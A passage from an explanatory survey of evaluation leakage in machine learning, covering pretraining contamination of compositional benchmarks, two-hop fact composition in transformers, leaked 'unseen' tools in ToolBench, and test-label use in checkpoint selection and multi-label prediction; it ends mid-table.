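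An MCD split guarantees that the test compounds are rare or absent in its own training part, but they may still appear in the text used to pretrain a model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this combination leakage. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) describes datasets such as SCAN and COGS as a poor fit for pretrained models for a similar reason.

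Pretraining has almost certainly covered most of the compounds in CFQ's English questions, since any large collection of English text contains phrases like "the director's spouse". It has probably covered fewer of the compounds in the queries. Qiu and colleagues considered the query formats they tested unlikely to occur in pretraining data, and their results fit this. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored about 57% on a random split of CFQ and 8% on the MCD splits when it learned only from examples in its prompt. If it had memorised the test compounds, the gap should have been much smaller.

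Newer models are harder to judge on CFQ, because it has been public for years and its test queries may be in their training data. This can rarely be checked because, as *CompoST* (2025) explains, developers often keep pretraining data secret, and even in public data a search finds little beyond exact matches.

Drozdov and colleagues argue that Codex had not memorised the answers, since it did worse without first breaking questions down. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, it scored 94.4% with that step and 80.8% with examples alone. This supports their argument for the 13.6 points the step added, but memorisation could still explain some of the 80.8%. They had also replaced Freebase's identifiers with readable names, so Codex could not have copied the published queries word for word.

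Experiments on other datasets give mixed evidence. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in the test datasets with words the models had not seen in pretraining. Accuracy fell sharply for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch. Familiar words had therefore helped, although unfamiliar words may also be harder simply because the models have had less practice with them. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on languages other than English, or only on program code, still improved results on SCAN and COGS. Those models can't have seen many of the English compounds, so some of the benefit must come from more general skills.

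Leakage can raise a score but should rarely lower it. PaLM's 8% is therefore still good evidence that it failed to recombine known parts, while Codex's 95% is weaker evidence that it succeeded. As with clients that train together on a citation graph, the share of unseen compounds depends on which data counts as seen. It is high if one counts only the training part of the split, and unknown if one counts everything the model has read.

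Xu and colleagues propose evaluating models without a split. They show a model the complete dataset and ask for a program that reproduces it, then score the program by its errors and by how compactly it captures the rules. In their task, each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a grid. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 out of 100 when each letter controlled a row, 27.3 when it controlled a column, and 0.7 when it controlled four random cells. The rule is equally compositional in all three cases, so the score also depends on how easily the model spots the pattern. Leaked combinations matter less in such a test because the model sees every combination anyway.

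## Two-step questions on synthetic facts: every fact seen, some never in the right place

To be sure which combinations in a test are new to a model, some researchers invent all the facts and train a small transformer on them from scratch, so they know how often the model saw each fact and in what kind of question. On some test questions, such a model is almost always wrong, although it saw every fact and every possible answer in training.

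### The experiment

Most of these studies follow a design that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. A program creates 2,000 entities and 200 relations. It gives each entity 20 of the relations, each pointing to a random entity, which makes 40,000 facts such as (Ana, boss, Ben). A two-step question consists of an entity and two relations, so "Ana, boss, friend" means "Who is the friend of Ana's boss?" The model has to answer without first writing down the bridge entity, Ben.

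The program then divides the 40,000 facts at random into 38,000 *paired* facts (95%) and 2,000 *isolated* facts (5%). The training set contains every fact as a single question, plus 273,600 two-step questions built only from paired facts, so isolated facts appear in training only as single questions.

Here is a tiny version with five people. The paired facts are:

- Ana's boss is Ben.
- Dan's friend is Ben.
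- Ben's friend is Cleo.
- Ben's boss is Dan.
- Cleo's neighbour is Eve.

The isolated facts are that Eve's boss is Ben and that Ben's neighbour is Dan. The two-step training questions are "Ana's boss's boss?" (Dan), "Dan's friend's friend?" (Cleo) and "Ben's friend's neighbour?" (Eve). There are then four types of test question, depending on which step uses an isolated fact. The papers label them with I for paired ("in-distribution") and O for isolated ("out-of-distribution"):

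| First fact | Second fact | Example | Label | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Paired | Ana's boss's friend? (Cleo) | Test-II | Succeeds |
| Isolated | Paired | Eve's boss's friend? (Cleo) | Test-OI | Succeeds, but later |
| Paired | Isolated | Ana's boss's neighbour? (Dan) | Test-IO | Fails |
| Isolated | Isolated | Eve's boss's neighbour? (Dan) | Test-OO | Fails |

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer for up to three weeks. The model learned in three stages. It first memorised the training data but could answer hardly any new two-step questions. Much later, it began to answer new questions made of two paired facts, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Later still, it learned to answer questions that start with an isolated fact, but it never learned to answer those that end with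 one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern after 3.5 million training steps. Accuracy was 100% when both facts were paired, over 80% when the first fact was isolated, and almost zero when the second was isolated.

### Covered as an answer, but not in its role

Ye and colleagues then tested what a fact needs to work in the second step. They removed some paired facts from the second step of every training question, but kept them as single facts and in the first step. In the small example, this would mean deleting "Dan's friend's friend?", the only training question that uses Ben's friend second, while keeping "Ben's friend's neighbour?". The model failed the test questions that needed one of these facts second, and its accuracy on all other questions did not change. Of the facts left in the second step, those that appeared there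 more often became usable earlier.

Missing labels cannot explain the near-zero accuracy. The two groups of facts share the same entities, and each entity is the answer to about 137 two-step training questions on average, so the unseen-label share u is zero and the accuracy ceiling of 1 − u is 100%. The split also meets the usual condition for composed questions, that every atom occurs in training and only the compounds are new. But the facts that these test questions need for their second step never appear as a second step in training.

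This gap can be measured in the same way as u, by the share w of test questions whose second fact never occurred as a second step in training. An ordinary transformer gets nearly all of these questions wrong, so its accuracy is at most about 1 − w. Unlike 1 − u, this limit has only been observed in one kind of model, and several remedies remove it.

A random split would have hidden the problem. The whole graph has 800,000 possible two-step questions. If 273,600 of them went to training at random, only about 0.1% of the remaining questions would need a second fact that was never second in training, so w would be about 0.1%. Even with the 95/5 division of facts, only 5% of all possible questions end with an isolated fact, so a model could fail every one of those and still get 95% on a test drawn from all possible questions. Separate scores for the four types reveal this failure.

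### Two separate graphs

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design with two graphs that share the same 50 relations but no entities. Each graph has 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The model trains on all 10,000 single facts and on 10,000 two-step questions from graph A. It is then tested on new two-step questions from graph A and on two-step questions from graph B, whose facts it has seen only as single facts.

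In this design, u depends on which training data we count. Each entity in graph B is the answer to about ten single facts but to no two-step training question. So u for the graph B test is zero over all the training data and 100% over the two-step questions alone. In the 95/5 design it is zero either way. Mixed questions are also impossible because no chain of facts connects the two graphs. Without them, we can't tell from a low score on graph B which step went wrong.

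An ordinary transformer scored below 20% on new questions from graph A and about 0% on graph B. A looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers twice, scored 71.1% and 8.3%. In the 95/5 design, Zhang and colleagues' looped model scored 84% on questions made of two isolated facts.

The separate entities may not be the main reason for the gap between 8.3% and 84%. Fu and colleagues trained on 2 two-step questions per fact in graph A, compared with 7.2 per paired fact in the 95/5 design. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang's finding that ordinary transformers need more than about 5.4 questions per fact to generalise even to new questions made of paired facts. The two-graph design also isolates half of all facts, which may matter. When Ye and colleagues isolated 20% of the facts, the model still learned to use them in the first step, but at 50% and 70% it did not.

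### Why the first step works and the second does not

A transformer processes text from left to right, so its internal state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. After "Eve, boss", the state is the same whether the question stops there or continues with "friend". Learning the single fact therefore also trains the first step of a two-step question.

A correct answer also requires that the second step can use the state that stands for Ben. Ye and colleagues compared the states that represent the same entity after different facts. The states produced by isolated facts gradually came to resemble those produced by paired facts, and accuracy on questions with an isolated fact first rose as the resemblance grew. They call this success illusory because it is a side effect of training on the paired facts. That seems too harsh for a model that correctly answers questions it has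 never seen, but the success depends on having enough paired facts.

The second step gets no such help. In "Ana, boss, neighbour", the input doesn't name Ben, so the lower layers must work out that he is Ana's boss before the upper layers can find his neighbour. But when the model learns "Ben, neighbour" as a single fact, the lower layers can do the whole lookup.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this division of labour. When they stopped the second relation from drawing on the first in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Making the corresponding change for single facts, by stopping the relation from drawing on the entity, had little effect. For single facts, the upper layers mostly pass on an answer that the lower layers have already found, so the upper layers never learn to look it up.

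Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much a model has to store. For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, there are 17,000 facts and 289,000 two-step questions. A model could memorise all 289,000 answers, store each fact once and use it in both steps, or store each fact twice, once for each step, for a total of 34,000 entries. Earlier research had found that transformers can store about two bits per parameter. The measurements best fitted storing each fact twice, although Johnston and colleagues do not consider them conclusive.

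Johnston and colleagues disagree with Ye and colleagues about the first step. Their models learned every individual fact, but could not use a fact in either step unless it had occurred in that step in training. Model size may explain the disagreement. The transformer of Ye and colleagues had roughly 57 million parameters for 40,000 facts, about 250 times the number needed to store the facts at two bits per parameter. The models of Johnston and colleagues had at most 15 million parameters and were often close to their capacity limit, which may have left no room for the slow third stage. Neither study tested this.

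### Remedies, and what they imply about the cause

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, one remedy is to use the same layers for both steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) did this on the 95/5 data in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. An ordinary eight-layer transformer stayed at zero accuracy on questions made of two isolated facts, however long it trained. A four-layer block applied twice learned to answer them, but only after its accuracy on paired facts was nearly perfect. This took about 7,000 passes through the training data, compared with about 2,000 for a version that applied the block four times.

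Zhang and colleagues' looped model scored 97% on questions where only the second fact was isolated and 84% where both facts were. When they trained it on English sentences made from Wikidata facts, it scored 79% and 66%.

Looping worked much less well on the two separate graphs, and Fu and colleagues investigated why. After one pass, their looped model identified the bridge entity with a probability of almost 1 on both graphs. However, the vector it sent to the second pass had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the entity's own input vector (1 would mean the same direction), so the layers received an input unlike those they had learned to handle. The researchers then mixed the entity's input vector into the vector sent to the second pass, without any further training. A 10% share raised accuracy on graph B from 8.3% to 25.9%, and a 50% share raised it to nearly 100%. Their DiscoLoop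 model does this mixing itself and reaches nearly 100% on both graphs.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found that ordinary transformers can do the task if the training data is changed. Their main experiment used a smaller graph with 200 entities and 20 relations. They trained an ordinary transformer on the usual data plus a second copy of each individual fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front. For example, "Ben, neighbour" also appeared as "placeholder, Ben, neighbour", which puts the relation where a two-step question has its second relation. Accuracy on questions made of two isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%.

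They also removed parts of the new data to see which ones mattered:

- If only the isolated facts had the second copy, the model still failed on isolated facts.
- If the paired facts and some of the isolated facts had it, the model succeeded partially.
- If all facts had it but there were no two-step training questions, the model failed on paired facts too.

So the paired facts must appear both in the right position and in the same format, presumably so that the model can connect that format with what it learns from the two-step questions. This also fits the idea that a transformer stores each fact twice, because training on the second copy encourages it to do so. On the full graph with 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts began to rise but had not reached 100% when training ended. When only some of the isolated facts were copied, accuracy did not rise at all.

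Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, propose a different cause. In training, Ben appears as an answer in some examples and as an input in others, and nothing forces the model to treat the two as the same thing. They added training examples in which the model only has to repeat an entity, such as the input "Ben" with the answer "Ben". Several kinds of transformer then answered nearly all two-step test questions correctly without seeing any two-step questions in training, as long as there was only one possible first relation. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose to nine.

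For a simplified one-layer model with one first relation, they prove that two-step questions succeed with the repetition examples and fail without them. They call the solution a shortcut because the model links Ana directly to the final answer. In this model, each word of the question adds its own scores to the possible answers. With several first relations, the scores from "Ana" would favour the answers reached through any of them, and the scores from "boss" are the same whoever the question is about, which would explain why accuracy falls.

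Venuto and Venuto tried repetition examples in their own setting, which has 20 relations that can occur in either step. Without two-step training questions, accuracy stayed at zero even for paired facts. They note that the two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result fits the decline that Lin and colleagues observed. Repetition examples seem to work only for very simple graphs.

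The most reliable remedy is to let the model write down the bridge entity. Once it has written "Ben", the second step is an ordinary single-fact question. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (*The Kinetics of Reasoning*, 2025) split the entities 90/10 instead of the facts, and tested two-step questions about the held-out tenth. Accuracy was 0% when the model answered directly and 100% when it had learned to write out the steps. With written steps, however, Johnston and colleagues' models always succeeded with facts held out of the second step, but never with people held out of the first.

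The table shows accuracy on test questions whose facts the model had seen only individually. The designs differ, so the numbers are not a ranking of the remedies.

| Remedy | Source | Design | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layers for both steps | Zhang and colleagues | 95/5 by fact | about 0% | 84% |
| Same layers, plus the entity's input vector | Fu and colleagues | Two graphs | 8.3% (looped) | nearly 100% |
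| Single facts also in second position | Venuto and Venuto | 95/5 by fact, small graph | about 0% | 100% |
| Repetition examples | Lin and colleagues | No two-step training | fails | nearly 100% with one first relation, less with more |
| Written-out steps | Pengmei and colleagues | 90/10 by entity | 0% | 100% |

### From small transformers to large language models

Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large language models, not a complete explanation. Some evidence suggests that the second step is also the weak point in pretrained models. Venuto and Venuto cite a study in which signs of the first step became stronger as models grew, while performance on the second barely changed. In another study they cite, researchers copied an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and the model answered up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong.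 This fits with the needed facts being in layers that the computation had already passed.

How facts appear in training also matters at larger scale. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model struggled to combine two facts from different paragraphs of its training text, but did much better when both had appeared in the same paragraph.

Pretrained models may also behave differently, because ordinary text repeats well-known facts in many forms, so few of them are as isolated as the facts in the experiments. Pretrained models can also repeat a word on request, which Lin and colleagues regard as a natural version of their repetition examples. When they fine-tuned such models on single facts, the models that learned to answer a two-step question also became more likely to give the answer when the first relation was missing from the prompt. This suggests that some correct answers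 came from a shortcut.

It is unclear how closely the proportions in the synthetic data match real text. Ye and colleagues assume that chains of facts are more common than isolated facts in real text. Zhang and colleagues report that a well-known dataset of two-step questions has only about 0.5 such questions per fact, compared with 7.2 in the synthetic data. They had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata to get enough two-step questions for their English experiment. The model in that experiment was trained from scratch, so its 66% result does not show how a pretrained model would perform.

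The problem applies only to facts that a model must recall from its weights and combine without writing out the steps. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) notes that it does not extend to facts given in the prompt. A test that supplies the documents therefore measures a different ability from one that relies on memory, even if the questions are identical. A low score on the memory test is hard to interpret without w, which nobody can calculate for a model whose training text is unknown. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by teaching the model invented facts and recording which ones appear in the second step during training.

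## Choosing tools: a test of "unseen" labels whose labels had been seen

Researchers who use a public benchmark instead of invented facts have to check what a model saw in training. In one popular benchmark for choosing software tools, some of the labels described as unseen had been seen in training.

Language models call software tools for things they can't do from memory, such as looking up tomorrow's weather. A catalogue can hold thousands of tools, too many to describe in one prompt, so a tool router works in two steps. A retriever compares the user's request with the text stored about each tool and picks a few candidates, and a language model then chooses one of them. The router's output is a tool, so each tool in the catalogue is a label.

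*LoSemB* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents past requests and tools as a two-sided graph, with an edge between each request and every tool it needs. Suppose the test request "Will it rain in Pune tomorrow?" needs a weather tool. Deleting copies of that question from the training data leaves the tool connected to other requests, such as "Do I need an umbrella in Oslo?" This is harmless when testing new requests for familiar tools, but it invalidates a test of new tools.

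### ToolBench and its "unseen" groups

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolBench, a dataset built on 3,451 tools from an online marketplace. ChatGPT received the documentation for a few functions at a time and wrote requests that would need them, nearly 200,000 in all. The pairs of requests and functions serve as training data for retrievers.

The benchmark tests three levels of generalisation: new requests for tools in the training data, new tools from a familiar category such as weather, and new tools from a new category. Some requests need one tool and others need several, which gives six test groups.

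Many of the online tools later stopped working. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded, so they replaced the live tools with stored and simulated responses. They kept the six groups but dropped the test requests that language models did not judge solvable, which left 765 of 1,100.

In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) compared these test requests with ToolBench's pool of training requests. All 765 appear in the pool, identical except for capitalization and spacing. ToolBench's example script for training a retriever removes only one of the six test groups, which leaves 314 of the 765 in the training data.

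The pool also has other requests for every correct tool in the two single-tool groups called unseen, which cover 95 and 77 tools. The unseen-label share u was zero in these groups when it should have been 100%. Chakraborty and colleagues found no step in the released code that removes the test tools. *ToolSearcher* (2026), published in September, still describes these groups as tests on unseen tools.

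This matters for retrievers trained on the pool and for methods that use the pool as a store of past experience. Of sixteen such methods, only two are reported to exclude the test requests and only two to exclude the test tools, though others may have done so without reporting it. The problem does not undermine the main experiment of Qin and colleagues, which gave the model the correct functions for each request and so needed no retriever.

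### Removing the copies, but not the tools

The obvious repair is to delete the test requests from the pool. Chakraborty and colleagues deleted 745 exact copies and 1,171 near-copies, then trained a simple classifier on 25,000 of the remaining requests. The classifier predicts a tool using only the words in the request, with more weight on rare words, and has no retriever or language model.

The classifier was right on 81.7% of the 729 test requests, and the best router with a language model was right on 58.7%. The classifier also led on the groups called unseen. The 729 requests exclude 36 whose tools had no usable description or a name like "test".

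It could do so because the classifier's training data covered almost every label. Depending on the random seed, only 1 to 4 of the 729 requests needed a tool missing from that data. ChatGPT had also written all the requests for each tool from the same documentation, so they share its vocabulary. A stricter filter, which removed 11,800 requests instead of 1,916, lowered the score only to 77.4%.

Retrievers gained from this exposure too. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained ToolBench's retriever and measured its recall@5, the share of correct tools among its first five candidates. When they removed requests for the held-out tools from the training data, recall@5 on new tools from familiar categories fell from 0.696 to 0.330. Training on a random sample of the original data of about the same size gave 0.705, so the smaller training set did not cause the drop. All their retrained versions scored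 far below the retriever that ToolBench released (0.953), for reasons they could not find, so the size of the effect on the released retriever is uncertain.

Earlier work had suggested the same. *ToolRerank* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) did remove the test tools from ToolBench's training data. Its trained retriever averaged 86.3% recall@5 on the groups with familiar tools and 64.0% on those with new ones. BM25, a keyword search that needs no training, improved from 42.7% to 51.7%, so the requests for new tools were not harder in themselves, at least for keyword matching.

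### A split without the labels

STUN-Bench (short for "StableToolBench, Truly UNseen") holds out the 172 tools of the two single-tool groups. It removes a request from the pool under either of two rules:

- **Label rule.** One of the request's correct tools is held out. This removes 20,289 requests.
- **Mention rule.** The name of a held-out tool appears in the request or in the information attached to it. This removes another 83,114.

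That leaves 90,704 requests. The 729 test requests fall into 309 that can be answered only with held-out tools and 420 others.

The label rule accounts for nearly all of the effect on recall. In one of the experiments described below, recall@5 on the 309 requests was 0.775 with the mention rule alone, 0.321 with the label rule alone and 0.333 with both. The mention rule removed almost half of the pool, but adding it to the label rule changed recall by only about one percentage point.

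Every run also trains the word-count classifier on the new pool and checks that it scores zero on the 309 requests. Its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − u, which is zero when u is 100%, so a single correct answer would prove that the pool contained a held-out label. The check takes little compute and would have exposed the old "unseen" groups immediately.

However, a classifier score of zero does not prove the split is clean. If a training request is labelled with one tool but describes another, the classifier never learns to predict the second tool, although a retriever might learn something about it. The mention rule guards against this leak.

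### Shared experience that helped, then hurt

The split was designed to test methods in which organisations share their experience of using tools. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated five organisations, each with 5,000 requests from the pool. Each organisation summarised its requests as notes on every tool it had used, including typical requests. The router used Jina-v2, a general-purpose retriever, to search a single index of the pooled notes and the official tool descriptions, and Llama 3.1 8B chose among five candidates.

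The table shows the share of requests for which the router chose a correct tool. The old setup removes the near-copies from the pool but keeps every test tool labelled.

| Method | Old setup, all 729 requests | New split, all 729 | New split, 309 held-out | New split, other 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| Descriptions and shared experience, one index | 0.587 | 0.422 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
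| Descriptions and shared experience, two indexes | – | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.553 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.817 | 0.367 | 0.000 | 0.637 |

Sharing experience in one index raised accuracy by 6 points on the old setup but lowered it by 11 points on the new split. The whole loss came from the held-out tools, where accuracy almost halved.

Unseen tools only partly explain the reversal. When Chakraborty and colleagues applied the stricter filter to the old setup, with all the test tools still labelled, the router with shared experience scored 0.480 in a single run, below the 0.528 for descriptions alone. A simpler way of pooling the notes matched descriptions. Much of the original gain had therefore come from paraphrases of the test requests. The comparison on the 309 held-out requests is better evidence about new tools.

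### Crowding

Unlike the classifier, the router can find a new tool by its description. Its accuracy on held-out tools falls for a different reason, which Chakraborty and colleagues call crowding. In their example, a catalogue has a weather tool that people have used hundreds of times and an air-quality tool added last week, and someone asks how bad the smog is in Delhi today. The stored weather questions are phrased much more like this question than the air-quality tool's official description is. These and similar stored questions rank higher, so tools that people have already used fill the five places and the right tool never reaches the language model.

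The measurements fit this account. On held-out requests, recall@5 fell from 0.689 with descriptions alone to 0.493 with one organisation's notes and 0.333 with all five. Even among the first 200 tools, the index with shared experience included a correct one for only 56% of the requests, compared with 96% for descriptions alone. Changing which index supplied the candidates changed accuracy by about 24 points, while changing the text the language model read about them changed it by less than one.

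The loss arose partly because each tool was ranked by its best-matching entry, so a tool with many stored requests had more chances to rank highly. Ranking each tool by the average of its entries cut the loss from 25 points to 11 but also removed the benefit for familiar tools.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the retriever. This table gives recall@5 on the 309 held-out requests:

| Retriever | Descriptions only | With shared experience | Loss in points |
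|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-v2 | 0.689 | 0.335 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.790 | 0.454 | 34 |
| BM25 | 0.689 | 0.421 | 27 |
| BGE-base | 0.764 | 0.502 | 26 |
| BGE-base, trained on the new split's pool | 0.878 | 0.807 | 7 |
| ToolBench's released retriever | 0.974 | 0.924 | 5 |
| ToolRet-e5 | 0.845 | 0.827 | 2 |

The first four retrievers are general-purpose, and the last three were trained to find tools. Training on pairs of requests and descriptions may teach a retriever to rank descriptions above text that looks like a request, but nobody has tested that explanation. The scores in the last two rows are also inflated, because the training data of both retrievers included test requests or requests for the held-out tools. On a catalogue unrelated to ToolBench, ToolBench's retriever found a correct tool for 0.5% of the held-out requests, while Jina-v2 found one for 17%.

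The fairest case is therefore BGE-base trained on the new pool. Its router chose a correct tool for 68.7% of held-out requests with descriptions alone and 66.5% with shared experience, a difference that could be due to chance. Crowding is a serious problem for routers built on general-purpose retrievers, and perhaps a minor one for the rest.

A simple fix is to keep experience in its own index and reserve three of the five places for tools found by their descriptions. With Jina-v2, this recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on held-out tools and improved accuracy on the others (see the first table). With the trained BGE-base, the same change raised accuracy on held-out tools from 68.7% to 72.3% but lowered it on the others from 70.6% to 67.6%.

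Zhuang and colleagues use the request–tool graph to help with new tools. Their method gives a new tool some of the characteristics of tools that served similar requests. On ToolBench requests that combine tools from one themed collection, the method's average of precision and recall fell from 71.5% to 68.5% when 30% of the test tools were new, while a plain trained retriever's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. But the method places each new tool in the graph through a request associated with it, so it requires at least one example of the tool in use, whereas STUN-Bench provides only a description of each new tool.

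### What the new split leaves open

"Unseen" in STUN-Bench means absent from the shared experience and from the data for the retriever trained on the new pool. The term does not cover the pretraining data of Jina-v2, Llama or any other model, and ToolBench has been public since 2023.

The reference answers are also imperfect. Two annotators checked 50 of the 309 held-out requests. For one request, the listed tool couldn't do the job. For another 23, it covered only part of the request or another tool would have served at least as well. These flaws make every router look worse than it is, but they hardly affect the comparison. Without those 24 requests, the loss from shared experience was 24.8 points instead of 25.6.

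A language model wrote the experience from tool descriptions. Real logs would be messier and less like the descriptions, and nobody has measured crowding with such logs.

### KinyaMed: new sentences around old phrases

A split can leak in the same way when all its test labels are meant to appear in training. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. The first dataset had a million rows, which a program generated from 184 symptom phrases by adding different openings, times and closing lines. Each phrase has one urgency label, and every row built on that phrase has the same label.

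One of the dataset's two splits held out whole families of rows, and no test row appeared word for word in training. However, all 114,321 test rows were built on phrases that also occurred in training, so a model could recognise the phrase and ignore the rest of the row. The split's description file had recorded this 100% overlap from the beginning, but people had looked only at its counts of repeated text and repeated families, which were both zero.

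The second version has 330,000 rows, all in Kinyarwanda, made from 165 phrases. Its splits keep all phrasings of a symptom together, whether in the patient's words or a relative's. Similarity thresholds like Refnd's would not have grouped them this way. For example, the two phrasings of "fever with a rash all over the body" have a word overlap of 0.40, far below the project's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. The grouping had to come from the authors' record of which phrases describe the same symptom.

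Closing the leak showed how little independent data there was. One of the new test sets has 17,942 rows but only nine distinct phrases: four critical, four urgent and one routine. A model trained on this version had 100% recall on routine messages, but this only required classifying one phrase correctly.

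## Test labels used before the final score, and test sets used too often

A test score can be too high even when the split is sound. Researchers may use the test labels to decide which version of a model to report, or compare so many versions on one test set that the best one wins partly by luck.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

In graph-level anomaly detection, each item is a whole graph, such as a molecule whose atoms are the nodes, and a detector has to pick out the unusual graphs. Known anomalies are scarce, so detectors usually train only on normal graphs. The score is the AUC on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

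Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, read the released code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark of 12 such detectors. While a detector trains, the code repeatedly measures its AUC on the test graphs and keeps the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) with the highest AUC. The UB-GOLD paper discloses tuning hyperparameters on test AUC and calls the results upper bounds, but it does not mention the checkpoint rule. Eight of the 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined also used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters.

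Reporting the checkpoint with the highest test score inflates the result even if no checkpoint is better than another. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true AUC of 70, and the measured values scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of 3 because the test set is small. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will be about 75.6 on average. Neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors, so the actual inflation is smaller.

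To measure it, Lu and Yan trained each detector and then applied three rules to the checkpoints of the same run:

- keep the one with the highest AUC on the test graphs, as UB-GOLD does;
- keep the final one;
- keep the one that gives the lowest average anomaly score to normal graphs held out from training, which requires no labelled anomalies.

Across nine datasets, UB-GOLD's rule scored 5.12 points higher than the final checkpoint (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24) and 4.13 points higher than the rule based on normal graphs. The average gain was at least 2 points for each of the 12 detectors. In a separate experiment where the anomalies and the normal graphs came from different datasets, the gain over the final checkpoint was 9.84 points.

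Part of such a gain could be real, because some checkpoints may be better than the last one. To test this, Lu and Yan split the test graphs of eight datasets into halves 200 times. Checkpoints chosen by their AUC on one half scored 2.86 points higher than the final checkpoint on the other half, and 6.50 points higher on the half used to choose them. The difference of 3.64 points, or 56% of the 6.50-point gain, is optimistic bias from reusing the same graphs. The 2.86 points are a real improvement, but a user without labelled anomalies could not find those checkpoints this way.

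The intervals around both parts are wide (1.70 to 5.64 for the optimism and 0.88 to 4.94 for the improvement), so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. Lu and Yan got a similar result when they picked the best training epoch in one run and used the same epoch in a run with a different random seed, where 2.55 of 5.32 points remained. When they shuffled the test labels so that there was nothing to detect, choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint still gained 3.80 points. This is an upper limit, because they searched the whole run, while UB-GOLD's code stops some runs early.

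This table gives the average AUC of the four best detectors and of a simple baseline that counts nodes, edges and small substructures:

| Detector | Final checkpoint | Best on normal graphs | Best on test graphs | Best on normal graphs, default hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| CVTGAD | 71.0 | 71.1 | 76.1 | 66.5 |
| OCGTL | 68.7 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 60.1 |
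| GOOD-D | 67.7 | 67.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 |
| Simple counts | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

SIGNET and CVTGAD rank above the 19 other detectors under all three checkpoint rules, although their order changes. Below them, the order depends on the rule, the hyperparameters and the random seed. The first three columns use hyperparameters that UB-GOLD's makers tuned on the test graphs, so only the last column avoids test labels. In that column, GOOD-D scores slightly higher than CVTGAD, and OCGTL falls below the simple counts. The default hyperparameters used there may still reflect earlier tuning on the same datasets.

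A score obtained without test labels can still depend on a trivial feature such as graph size. On the AIDS dataset, graph size alone gives an AUC of 98.7. When Lu and Yan paired normal and anomalous test graphs with similar numbers of nodes and edges, the average AUC of eight detectors on six datasets fell from 61.1 to 53.8. They also found a mistake in the code that loads two toxicity datasets, which makes the detectors train on active molecules as normal examples and then treats active molecules as the anomalies in the test.

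Raisi and Nazarzehi Had measured a more direct use of the test answers in their ship-tracking data. Some models predict 16 possible courses for a ship, and the evaluation counts only the one closest to the course it really took. This cut the error of one model by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2. The same scoring cut the error of a simple rule, which assumes constant speed and direction with random noise added, by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. Scoring the best of several predictions is a fair way to check that they cover the possible courses, but it does not measure the accuracy a navigator would get, because nobody knows in advance which of the 16 will be closest.

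### Telling the model how many labels to predict

In many graphs a node can have several labels, such as a blogger with two interests. The usual method trains one yes-or-no classifier per label and scores every label for each node. The researcher then has to decide how many of the top-scoring labels to assign. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers*, found that hundreds of papers, and perhaps thousands, had taken this number from the test labels. If a test node had three labels, the program assigned it the three highest-scoring labels.

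The split itself can be perfect here, since no test item influences training. The information enters at the moment of prediction.

Knowing the number removes a whole class of errors. If node i has Kᵢ labels and the model predicts K̂ᵢ of them, Lin and colleagues prove that

micro-F1 ≤ 2 Σ min(K̂ᵢ, Kᵢ) / Σ (Kᵢ + K̂ᵢ).

Suppose one node has 1 label, another has 3, and a model ranks the labels perfectly but always predicts 2 labels per node. Its micro-F1 is 2 × (1 + 2) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. If the model is given the true number of labels for each node, it scores 1.

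The obvious honest method is to assign a label whenever its classifier gives it a probability above 50%. This does badly, because each label is rare and the classifiers say "no" to almost everything, leaving many nodes with no label at all. Better methods choose a separate threshold for each label by cross-validation on the training data. The table gives F1 scores on a graph of bloggers and a graph of proteins. The classifiers used DeepWalk, a popular method that turns each node into a vector:

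| How the number of labels is decided | Bloggers, macro-F1 | Bloggers, micro-F1 | Proteins, macro-F1 | Proteins, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
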